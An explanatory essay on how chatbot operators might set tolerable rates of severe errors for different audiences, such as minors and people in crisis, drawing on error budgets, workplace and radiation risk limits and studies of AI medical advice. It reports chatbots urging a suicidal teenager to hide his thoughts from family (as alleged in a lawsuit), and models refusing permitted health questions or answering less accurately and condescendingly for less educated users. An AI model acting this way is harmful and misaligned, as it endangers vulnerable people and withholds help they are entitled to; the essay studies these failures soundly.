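# How the Audience Should Change an AI System's Tolerance for Rare Severe Errors

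## What a rare severe error is and why the audience matters

An error tolerance is the failure rate that a system's operator decides in advance to accept. Engineers have long set such tolerances for web servers and aircraft parts, and the companies that run AI chatbots now have to set them for conversations. Setting one for a chatbot is harder because the same model serves almost everyone. It answers both nurses and fourteen-year-olds, often through the same text box, and an answer that suits one can harm the other.

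Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to start fasting, and it replies with a daily schedule and says that the hunger usually fades after the first week. A healthy adult who follows this advice probably won't be harmed, but the same exchange could give a fifteen-year-old with anorexia a confidently worded plan for eating less during an illness that can kill her.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this kind of difference in *Safe for Whom?*. They collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models and had professionals write profiles of users at low, medium and high vulnerability. Another model then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a user with a particular profile. The same answers scored 5 ("safe") for a generic user but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For low-vulnerability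 users, the generic score was, if anything, slightly too harsh. No human experts checked the ratings, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

### The basic terms

A *severe error* is an output or action that can plausibly lead to death, serious injury, abuse or lasting psychological harm. A wrong date or a tasteless joke does not qualify. Whether an output is a severe error can depend on its audience, meaning the people who receive it, grouped by whatever changes their risk. The fasting schedule is a severe error for the teenager but an ordinary answer for the healthy adult. Other outputs are severe errors for any audience. If a chatbot gives ten times the normal dose of a drug as the normal dose, that is a severe error even when the reader is a pharmacist. But a pharmacist will probably notice the mistake, which lowers its *harm probability*, the chance that a severe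 error, once it occurs, leads to serious harm in a given audience.

The *error rate* is the number of severe errors per conversation, and it means little unless the audience and the traffic it refers to come with it. *Exposure* is the number of conversations an audience has with the system in a given period. Multiplied together, the three quantities give a rough forecast:

expected serious harms = exposure × error rate × harm probability

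Suppose an assistant handles 100 million conversations a month and makes one severe error per million, or 100 a month. Ordinary adults have 90 million of the conversations, and each severe error has a 1 in 100 chance of causing them serious harm. Minors and otherwise vulnerable people have the other 10 million, and for them the chance is 1 in 10. If the error rate is the same in both groups, the adults encounter 90 errors a month, with 0.9 expected serious harms, and the vulnerable users encounter 10 errors, with 1.0 expected serious harms. The vulnerable users then have a tenth of the conversations but slightly more than half of the expected harm. Their error rate is probably higher than the adults', since many severe errors can arise in conversations about self-harm or starvation.

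Average exposure can also mislead. According to OpenAI's first report on teenage use, teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch (Reuters, carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026). The low average is reassuring about most teenagers but gives almost no information about the heaviest users.

Operators who want to treat audiences differently need at least two sets of rules. The *standard policy* applies to users the system treats as ordinary adults, and the stricter *protected policy* applies to those it treats as minors or otherwise vulnerable. A *miss* occurs when a vulnerable user gets the standard policy, and a *false alarm* occurs when an ordinary adult gets the protected policy. Neither error necessarily causes harm. For example, a teenager who gets the standard policy but asks only about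 algebra is not harmed.

The absence of a miss does not guarantee safety either. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) gives an example of each problem. The misses occurred when testers registered accounts as adults and then told the chatbot that they were 13. Over many days of testing, the accounts never switched to the teenage version. The protected policy itself also failed. On accounts with the teenage protections, ChatGPT still failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought were needed. OpenAI replied that tests in the assessment did not accurately reflect how its teenage safeguards work, but its specific objection was about alerts to parents, which can take hours to become active after a parent links an account.

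*Overrefusal* means refusing or weakening an answer that would have been safe and useful. False alarms are one cause, but a protected policy can also fail the people it is meant to protect. For example, a teenager who asks how to help a friend who is cutting herself might receive only a phone number. A safety score alone is therefore not enough to rank two systems. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), an early benchmark that assumes safety standards vary with a user's profile and background, scores both safety and helpfulness to the particular user.

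### The error budget, and where it stops working

Site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, uses an *error budget* to manage failures that can't be eliminated. The budget is one minus the reliability target. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on the subject, gives the example of a service that aims to answer 99.999% of queries in a quarter. Its budget is 0.001%, so a fault that causes 0.0002% of queries to fail uses a fifth of it. While some budget remains, developers may release new versions. Once it is gone, releases pause and the engineers turn to testing and repair. Google adds the condition that the reliability team must have the authority to stop a launch.

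For harm, the budget is the number of severe errors, rather than failed queries, that the operator tolerates in a period before it must restrict or repair the system. If the operator of the invented assistant wants 99.9999% of conversations to be free of severe errors, its budget is 100 a month. Much of the budget's usefulness carries over. The operator sets the number before an incident, so a team under pressure to ship cannot decide afterwards that the latest failure was tolerable. Google's reason for not pursuing perfect reliability also applies. One further increment of reliability may take a hundred times as many resources as the one before it, and for a chatbot it also brings overrefusal.

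Google's storage system Bigtable is a precedent for serving separate audiences. Some teams needed instant responses and others ran bulk analysis overnight, and building all of it to the highest standard would have cost too much. Google therefore offered two kinds of cluster, which can run on the same hardware and software. Running a standard and a protected policy on one model follows the same logic, but Bigtable's clients knew what they needed and asked for it. AI users can't be relied on to do the same, because a teenager can request the wrong policy by entering a false birth date and a person in crisis may not ask for either one.

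The analogy fails when harm is averaged across users. An uptime target of 99.99% allows about 52 minutes of downtime a year. Spread over all users, that causes each of them some irritation, which the service can make up for by working the next day. A death falls entirely on one person, and a million good answers to other people do not compensate her. An operator therefore should not rely on a single pooled budget, because it could stay well within the total while nearly all of the errors fell on one small audience.

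Unused error budget also means something different for severe errors. Google's engineers want to exceed their target, but not by much, because they could have put the extra effort into new features. An operator that ends the month 40 severe errors under budget has no reason to want those 40. It can infer only that its rules may be stricter than necessary and that it should check for overrefusal. Severe errors are also harder to measure, because a failed query is recorded in a server log, while the operator may never learn what a user did after closing the conversation.

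Google treats some failures as worse than others. Its engineers would promptly fix missing profile pictures in a contacts application, but they would consider it appropriate to take the whole service down if it showed one user's private contacts to another. Google notes that for safety-critical systems, the tolerance for risk is usually part of the product's definition. A chatbot that talks to people about suicide is more like those systems than like a photo server.

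### Why rarity does not settle the matter

A person who has ten conversations a week with the hypothetical assistant would wait about 1,900 years, on average, for a severe error, while the assistant's operator sees 100 a month. Someone can honestly defend the system by citing the individual risk, since people accept small risks of death whenever they drive. But the defence works only for users whose own risk is near the average, and vulnerable users cannot assume that theirs is.

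The best-known public figures on how many such users there are come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates the share of weekly users, and of messages, that show signs of three kinds of trouble. Raicu, an internet ethicist at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. Using that number, the Australian Psychological Society estimated that 560,000 weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent.

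| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People at 800 million users | People at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

One person can show several kinds of sign, so adding up the rows overstates the total. At 800 million users, the combined group is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million people. The message column for suicide also uses a broader test than the user column, because it includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

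The last column is a projection. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) put the weekly users of OpenAI's products at more than one billion, but CTV News reported that this figure covers all of the company's products, including its programming tool Codex. The 2025 shares describe only ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not seem to have published newer ones. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) gave a new count of 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence figures. OpenAI cautioned in 2025 that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed, and both its models and its user base have changed a good deal since then.

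These are estimates of exposure, and multiplying them by the failure rate in OpenAI's tests would not show how many people were harmed. In results published the same day, the updated model complied with the desired behaviour in 91% of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people gives 108,000 a week, but OpenAI picked the test conversations because models tend to fail on them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the warning that such error rates do not represent average traffic. An answer that falls short of the company's guidelines is also not necessarily a severe error. For real traffic, OpenAI reported only that the rate of inadequate answers on self-harm and suicide had fallen by an estimated 65%, without giving the original rate. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often the system fails the people who are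 exposed.

### Tolerance, threshold and testing

How much risk to tolerate, where to set a threshold and how much testing to demand are separate decisions. People confuse them, perhaps because all three tend to produce a percentage.

The tolerance is a value judgement about how many severe errors are acceptable, in which audience, over what period, and in exchange for what benefit. Measurement can show the consequences of a given tolerance, but it cannot determine what the tolerance should be.

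Many systems use a classifier, a model that scores a conversation for signs of youth or distress. The operator sets a threshold, the score at which the protected policy or a refusal takes over. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms. When the condition is rare, each miss avoided brings many false alarms, a tradeoff OpenAI compares to medical screening. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike, then screening a million people finds 99 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flags 9,999 who are not. A team that adjusts the threshold until complaints stop has chosen its tolerance for errors without discussing it.

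Testing is about how much evidence the operator needs before it believes that the system meets the tolerance. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts and required a score of 95% on each of five severe harms. ChatGPT fell short on three of them after the launch of its version for teenagers. The 95% is a pass mark on a chosen set of prompts. As a tolerance, it would be indefensible, because it would permit one severe error in every twenty such conversations with a child.

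The amount of testing should not simply follow the amount of traffic either. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), a survey of what health benchmarks contain, found 73 queries involving suicidal ideation, or 0.39% of the total, and 36 involving self-harm. Only nine of the 73 came from the conversational benchmarks that resemble a chatbot's work. Yet 0.39% is about eight times the share of ChatGPT messages in which OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a benchmark that mirrored real use would contain even fewer. Nine queries cannot distinguish a system that fails once in a hundred times from one that fails once in a million, however strict the tolerance or sensitive the threshold.

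### Traits, roles and passing states

The word "vulnerable" covers conditions that change over time in very different ways. Age is a trait that changes slowly and predictably, so an operator that has established it once can rely on the answer for years. Patient and clinician are roles, which depend more on the setting than on the person. A nurse who looks up a dose at work may ask about her own chest pain that evening from the same account. A hospital that buys a tool for its staff can establish the user's role by controlling who logs in, but the operator of a public chatbot cannot.

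*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots during mental health crises, defines such a crisis as a moment when psychological distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope. A crisis can begin and end within days, and it can happen to people whom no age check or other demographic filter would pick out. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who spent the summer of 2024 travelling and climbed Kilimanjaro. That autumn she complained of poor sleep and anxiety, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. She confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and she later died.

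Because these states can be temporary, they also change how to read the prevalence figures. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of the users active in one week. Some of those people will be well a month later, and others will have taken their place, so the number who pass through such a state over a year must be at least as large as the weekly figure and is probably much larger. A permanent label on the account would suit few of them. In 2026 OpenAI described its alternative, which it calls safety summaries. A model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises.

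Some conditions don't fit neatly into any of these categories. The teenager who asked about fasting has a trait, her age, and also an illness that may last for years with periods of recovery. Knowing her birth date would not reveal the illness.

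## Why the same error harms some people more

In the worked example, a severe error was ten times as likely to cause serious harm to a vulnerable user as to an ordinary adult. The figure is invented, but a gap that large can come from several modest differences. Bad advice usually does serious harm only if the user misses the error and acts on it, nobody else steps in, and the action is dangerous for that person. The chances below, also invented, reproduce the tenfold gap.

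| Step after a severe error | Ordinary adult | Vulnerable user |
|---|---|---|
| The user does not notice the error | 50% | 80% |
| The user acts on it | 40% | 70% |
| Nobody else steps in | 50% | 90% |
| The action leads to serious harm | 10% | 20% |
| All four (the harm probability) | 1% | about 10% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the probability of harm. No step is more than twice as likely for the vulnerable user. Some harm doesn't require these steps, since a cruel reply can hurt someone in crisis as she reads it. The error rate can also differ between audiences, because vulnerable users may ask different questions, phrase them differently and get worse answers.

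### Susceptibility to the content

Just as the fasting schedule is more dangerous to someone who is already starving, some ideas are more dangerous to someone who is already mentally unwell. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who enthusiastically says he can drive around the clock because he realised he was invincible after two nights without sleep. ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the belief by asking curious questions. The same questions would do no harm to a novelist trying out a character. Susceptibility therefore raises the harm probability. It also raises the error rate, because more of the outputs susceptible people receive count as severe errors.

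For adolescents, the concern is mostly about trust. The American Psychological Association warned in a June 2025 health advisory that adolescents may struggle to tell a chatbot's simulated empathy from human understanding (quoted in Gallagher, 2025, *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being*). It concluded that young people will probably place "heightened trust" in AI characters and be more open to their influence, especially when the characters pose as friends or mentors. This is an expert inference from how adolescents develop, not a measured difference in trust between teenagers and adults.

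The American Academy of Pediatrics reports that 68% of teenagers are somewhat or very concerned about AI giving them inaccurate or biased information. But a girl who doubts what a chatbot tells her about history may still confide in one that has responded kindly to her for weeks. If so, the case for stricter rules is stronger when teenagers use chatbots for companionship than when they use them for homework. Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* cites a report by the nonprofit Common Sense in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions and more than half used them regularly.

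### Noticing the error

A person without medical training is less likely to spot a wrong answer about her health and less likely to mention the facts on which a right answer depends. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured the combined effect in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), a randomised, preregistered study led from the University of Oxford. It enrolled 1,298 members of the public, some of whom worked through medical scenarios with the help of a language model while a control group had no AI.

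*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios by themselves, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Those people did no better than the control group, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026). The models often named the right condition partway through the conversation, but they failed to draw out a missing detail or to make sure the person's final decision reflected the diagnosis.

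An incomplete description produces more wrong answers, and a user who can't judge the answers is more likely to act on a wrong one. The gap of 60 percentage points is not a rate of severe errors, though, because someone who misidentifies her illness may still go to hospital in time.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested how newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic handle the start of such a conversation. They wrote four cases in which a patient opens with a vague message and reveals the danger later. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. One patient wrote that he was throwing up and suspected food poisoning. He later revealed that he had diabetes treated with insulin and had skipped a dose, which can be fatal. None of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or regular medication.

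A general instruction to ask questions first cut the 9 to zero, but even then only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The chest pain case went better from the start. All three models opened with emergency warnings when the patient began by saying his chest hurt. The models' caution seems to have depended on how alarming the patient made the problem sound, which puts people who play down their symptoms or don't know which ones matter at a disadvantage. With only four cases, each run once, these counts show a pattern but are too few to estimate a rate.

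The way researchers pose the questions also affects the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of that figure to the test's format, because models' clinical decisions change with the design of the prompt. The same paper rejects the conclusion that natural conversation would solve the problem, and in the Oxford study it made the results much worse. An operator therefore cannot assume that an exam-style test overstates the error rate, and it should not use either headline percentage as the error rate in its own forecast.

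### Worse answers for some users

Part of the problem in the medical studies was that users left out information. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found that models can also answer the same question less accurately because of who is asking. They placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. They used 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

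GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all answered the misconception questions less accurately when a biography described the user as less educated or a non-native speaker than when they saw no biography. The results on science questions were less consistent, and GPT-4's small drops in accuracy for less educated users were not statistically significant. Accuracy was generally lowest for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Claude also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when it saw no biography. Some of the refusals concerned anatomy, women's health or drugs. About 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language.

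All three models are long out of date, and few real users introduce themselves with a biography. Language models also wrote some of the biographies and may have produced caricatures. But chatbots that remember earlier conversations store something like a biography of the user, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues pointed out. That complicates any attempt to protect people by telling the model they are vulnerable, because this information might make its answers less accurate.

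A larger experiment, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), has since repeated part of the finding. It varied the English itself and left out the biographies. A model translated Chinese speakers' real requests for writing help into English, each at several levels of fluency. Then 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered 5,000 of these versions. Each extra point on a four-point scale for one dimension of fluency, such as vocabulary or organisation, raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. If the effect is linear, going from the worst to the best score on one dimension would add at most about 0.4 points.

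That difference is modest, and the scores came from another model and matched human ratings only moderately well. The requests were for writing tasks such as summaries and personal messages, so the experiment can't show whether weak English leads to dangerous medical advice. It does support the narrower claim that some people get worse answers even before they have to judge them. This raises their error rate, and if less education or weaker English also makes the answers harder for them to check, it raises their probability of harm too.

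### Reliance and long exposure

Reliance mainly affects the second step of the chain, acting on the answer. Someone with no doctor to ask may have nothing to compare a chatbot's reply with, and so may be more likely to act on it. The *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (American Psychological Association, 2025) attributes much of the use of chatbots for mental health to loneliness and a shortage of affordable care, especially in rural and under-resourced areas. So the people with the fewest alternatives may rely on the answers most.

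Reliance can also be emotional. OpenAI looks for signs that a user has become attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In its October 2025 tests on difficult conversations of this kind, the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. Emotional reliance can raise the error rate as well, because a reply that encourages a user to withdraw from other people may itself be a severe error.

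The people who use a system most can also face a higher error rate. More conversations give them more chances of meeting an error, which the forecast already counts as exposure, but a very long conversation can make each answer less safe. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent and then, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

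OpenAI has since reported improvements. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% where the warning signs were in separate conversations. OpenAI gave neither starting rate, so it is unclear how often the models still respond unsafely.

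Suppose that in the worked example all of this triples the vulnerable users' error rate to three per million, while the assistant's overall rate stays at one per million. Vulnerable users then encounter 30 of the month's 100 severe errors, and ordinary adults encounter 70. With harm probabilities of 10% and 1%, we would expect 3.0 serious harms among vulnerable users and 0.7 among ordinary adults. Vulnerable users make up a tenth of the traffic but account for about four-fifths of the expected harm. An operator watching only the overall error rate would see no change.

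### Harm that builds over months

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive that August, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death over months of conversation. According to *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. Late that autumn he told it that he felt lonely and empty, and in December he told it that he found the thought of suicide calming. His parents allege that from January ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes with crisis resources, and urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family. They also allege, as Fortune (2025) reported, that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

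OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Claims Journal (2025) summarized the company's reply, filed that November. Its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. They also said that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, and that people had ignored his cries for help. In a passage Futurism quoted, they argued that his "misuse" of the product caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) describes the chat excerpts in the complaint as selective and in need of context. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

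On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families in the wider litigation waiting in a San Francisco court to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated lawsuits.

The two accounts of the chats conflict less than they seem to, because thousands of chats could include both more than 100 referrals to help and a number of dangerous answers. A test that scored one message at a time would count the referrals as successes. If the parents are right, the harm also came from replies that few reviewers would flag. The parents say ChatGPT told Adam, after his dog and his grandmother had died, that feeling nothing can be the brain's way of protecting itself. That reply is reasonable on its own for a grieving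 teenager. An error rate per conversation can miss this kind of harm because no single conversation contains all of it.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't justify an operator tolerating more errors, though they may matter a great deal to a court deciding what caused his death. People with such a history are probably at high risk of harm from an error, and OpenAI estimates that many people with suicidal thoughts use ChatGPT.

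### Who else can catch the mistake

If a chatbot suggests a wrong dose to a nurse, a pharmacist may catch the mistake, but a teenager using the chatbot alone has no one to catch it. Having fewer people around makes an error more likely to cause harm, but it usually doesn't change the error rate, because the chatbot gives the same answer whoever else might see it.

Other people can help only if they know that something is wrong. Sophie Rottenberg told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist. OpenAI lets parents who link their accounts to a teenager's receive safety notifications about the teenager's use, and in February 2026 it announced a forthcoming feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to alert when they may need support. If such alerts cut the chance that nobody steps in from 90% to 50% in the invented chain, the vulnerable user's probability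 of harm would fall from about 10% to 5.6% without any change to the model's answers.

Family and friends can also raise the error rate if they play down a user's symptoms and the user passes the reassurance on to the chatbot. Some of the ChatGPT Health cases included this kind of reassurance. Hua and colleagues report that in borderline cases it changed the chatbot's advice, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds of a shift were 11.7 times as high, although the confidence interval was wide, from 3.7 to 36.6.

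### What vulnerable users stand to gain

A reasonable objection to stricter rules is that vulnerable people also gain the most from access. A lonely adult in a town without a therapist can't choose good care instead of a chatbot, and a frightened teenager may tell a chatbot something she would never tell her parents. The shortages that the American Psychological Association describes make this plausible. But they explain only why people turn to chatbots, and someone who does so out of need can still end up worse off.

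There is some evidence that models help users. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, simulated patients said they planned to do something risky, such as drink alcohol and sleep off a pain in the upper abdomen, or massage a swollen calf that might contain a blood clot. Even without special instructions, the models corrected the plan in 8 of 9 cases. A patient with nobody else to ask would gain the most from that correction. Zhou and colleagues found that models largely avoid copying a user's spelling and grammar mistakes, which is useful to someone writing in a second language. Even the Raine complaint says ChatGPT helped Adam in the first few months with schoolwork, the rules for teenage drivers and his plans for college.

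None of this shows that vulnerable people gain the most. In *Lost in Translation*, the least fluent writers got some help, but less than fluent writers did. In the Oxford study, members of the public with access to a model did no better than the control group, although identifying an illness in a scenario is a poor measure of how much a patient listener might help an isolated person.

Before an operator tightens its rules to protect people, it needs to estimate the harm its system prevents as well as the harm it causes. If the invented assistant prevents one serious harm in every million conversations with vulnerable users, it prevents 10 a month while causing 3. Refusing every conversation about health or distress might avoid most of the 3 but fail to prevent most of the 10. Claude's refusals to explain anatomy to less educated users had the same drawback on a small scale, since they withheld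 information that the model gave correctly to other people.

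## Setting a tolerable error rate for each audience

An operator that knows roughly how easily each audience comes to harm can work backwards from the harm it is willing to tolerate to the error rate it has to achieve. Take one user over a year. She has *k* conversations, a share *r* of them contain a severe error, and a share *h* of those errors (the harm probability) do her serious harm. As long as the result is small, her risk for the year is about k × r × h. If the operator decides that this risk must not exceed *B*, the highest error rate it can tolerate is

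r = B / (k × h)

The table applies the formula to two audiences of the invented assistant.

| Invented figures | Ordinary adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated yearly risk of serious harm per person (B) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Conversations per person per year (k) | 500 | 500 |
| Harm probability (h) | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Tolerable error rate (r) | 2 in 1 million | 4 in 100 million |

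From here on, these lower harm probabilities replace the 1% and 10% in the earlier forecast. For adults, k × h is 0.5, so the tolerable error rate is a millionth divided by 0.5, or 2 in a million. For minors, k × h is 2.5, so the rate is a ten-millionth divided by 2.5, or 4 in 100 million, which is fifty times stricter than the limit for adults.

The factor of fifty is five multiplied by ten. The five is an estimate of how much more likely an error is to harm a minor than an adult, and the operator would have to change it if better evidence showed that minors were only twice as likely to be harmed. The ten is an ethical choice about how much risk a child should bear compared with an adult. The operator has to defend that choice with reasons because no experiment can refute it.

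The rates also give an error budget for each audience. Suppose that minors have 10 million of the assistant's 100 million monthly conversations and adults have the rest. The monthly budget is 180 severe errors for adults and 0.4 (about five a year) for minors. If the assistant makes one severe error per million conversations in both groups, it makes 90 a month with adults, which is half their budget, and 10 with minors, which is 25 times theirs. A pooled budget of 180 would hide the problem, because the total is only 100.

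The formula is only as accurate as its value for k. A teenager who has 5,000 conversations a year, about 14 a day, runs ten times the risk that the operator meant to tolerate. She may also use other companies' chatbots, each with its own B. Because r is a rate per conversation, it also doesn't capture harm that builds up over months.

### Precedents for different tolerances

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published figures that work much like B. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the highest tolerable yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. HSE says the public's limit is ten times lower because the public has the risk imposed on it "in the wider interest of society". Below 1 in a million, HSE considers a risk broadly acceptable for both groups because it is tiny compared with the background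 risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. Between these limits, people may run a risk for the sake of its benefits, provided that whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

HSE describes the figures as guidelines and allows exceptions. "Fairly exceptional groups" of workers may exceed the 1 in 1,000 limit, and emergency crews may briefly take a risk that would otherwise be intolerable to save lives. Actual risks also rarely reach the limits. In 1999/2000, even workers in mining and quarrying, a category that included offshore oil and gas, died at a rate of about 1 in 14,600.

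HSE gives no separate number for children. When young people are involved, public concern often outweighs the calculated risk. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure activities for the young, although the historic risk of death was low. British law also bans under-18s from certain work in lead smelting and battery manufacture.

The gap between workers and the public is wider in radiation protection. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends a limit for workers of 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, with no single year above 50. The millisievert measures radiation dose weighted by the harm it does. For the public, the limit is 1 millisievert a year, though in special circumstances a single year may exceed it if the five-year average stays within the limit.

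ICRP set the two limits on different grounds, as Cool explains in *On what basis are the occupational dose limits set to be higher*. It judged that a worker's total dose becomes unacceptable at about 1,000 millisieverts over a working life, which carries a risk of roughly 5%. For the public, it also considered natural background radiation, which is about 1 millisievert a year excluding radon. Cool adds that choosing the limits involves "social judgments". ICRP also advises on setting lower ceilings for individual sources. It associates doses of up to 20 millisieverts with people who benefit from the situation and can receive training and individual monitoring, and reserves the strictest band, 1 millisievert or less, for people who get little or no personal benefit.

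ICRP makes exceptions to its radiation dose limits and tightens them for some people. Patients have no dose limit for their own medical treatment. Informed volunteers may exceed the limits to save lives, and people who knowingly care for a patient after radioactive treatment are generally exempt from the public limit. Pregnant workers get extra restrictions.

Unlike these two precedents, the US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 makes age the main reason for its gap. The act, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) quotes it, requires regulators to add a tenfold margin of safety for infants and children when they assess pesticide effects that appear only above a certain dose. The margin allows for possible toxicity before and after birth and for incomplete data. EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for infants and children.

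EPA does use this exception. In *Newly Available Data to be Incorporated into Pyrethroid Proposed Interim Decisions* (2019), EPA concluded that it could reduce the children's factor for a group of insecticides from three to one, which removes the extra margin. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2011), a court partly overturned a decision in which EPA had failed to explain why it left out the tenfold factor. But the court refused to make EPA finish a screening programme for hormone-disrupting chemicals before reducing the factor.

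A gap of ten or twenty has respectable precedents, but they don't all support the same conclusion about chatbots. HSE and ICRP allow more risk for workers than for the public. The nearest equivalent to a trained, monitored worker is a clinician using a tool at a hospital, while an ordinary adult at home is more like a member of the public. The pesticide rule is closer to the case of minors, but because it addresses toxicity and missing data, it's better suited to estimating h than to choosing B. An operator without good data on how errors affect minors could copy it by assuming a harm probability for minors ten times that for adults until the data justify a smaller figure.

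### Counting susceptibility once

An operator might count the same fact twice by multiplying h by five because minors are more easily harmed, then dividing B by ten for the same reason. The resulting rate, fifty times stricter than for adults, may look justified. But if susceptibility is the operator's only argument, it should leave B at 1 in a million, which makes the tolerable rate for minors 4 in 10 million, five times stricter than for adults.

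An operator can test its reason for lowering B by supposing that a severe error is equally likely to harm a fifteen-year-old and a forty-year-old. If the operator would still want a lower risk for the fifteen-year-old, perhaps because she can't meaningfully agree to the risk, it has a separate reason for lowering B. Otherwise, the difference in B was a second allowance for susceptibility.

ICRP's figures pass this check fairly well. ICRP estimates the harm per 1,000 millisieverts at 5.7% for the whole population and 4.2% for adults, a ratio of about 1.4. Even for exposure in early childhood, it puts the lifetime cancer risk at no more than about three times that of the whole population. Susceptibility therefore explains only a small part of the twentyfold gap between workers and the public, and the rest has to come from considerations such as benefit, training and natural background.

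Susceptibility can also enter the calculation a third time, through the definition of a severe error, which should depend on the audience. If reviewers respond to a young audience by labelling many mildly worrying answers as severe, the average "severe" answer becomes less dangerous. The operator then has to lower h, because otherwise it would apply a harm probability estimated for the worst answers to a count that includes many milder ones.

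### Reasons for a lower tolerance

An operator that cares only about total expected harm has little use for B. It compares the harm each improvement would prevent with its cost. Because an error does five times as much expected harm to a minor, the operator should be willing to spend up to five times as much to prevent it. This reasoning supports the factor of five but not the factor of ten. HSE objects that it also sets no upper bound on anyone's risk, so a large enough benefit to the majority could justify almost any danger to a few.

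A cap on each person's risk supplies the missing bound. HSE describes the cap as resting on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. But an equal right alone gives everyone the same B, so the rate for minors is again only five times stricter. HSE objects that caps push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases and towards precautions that cost far more than they achieve.

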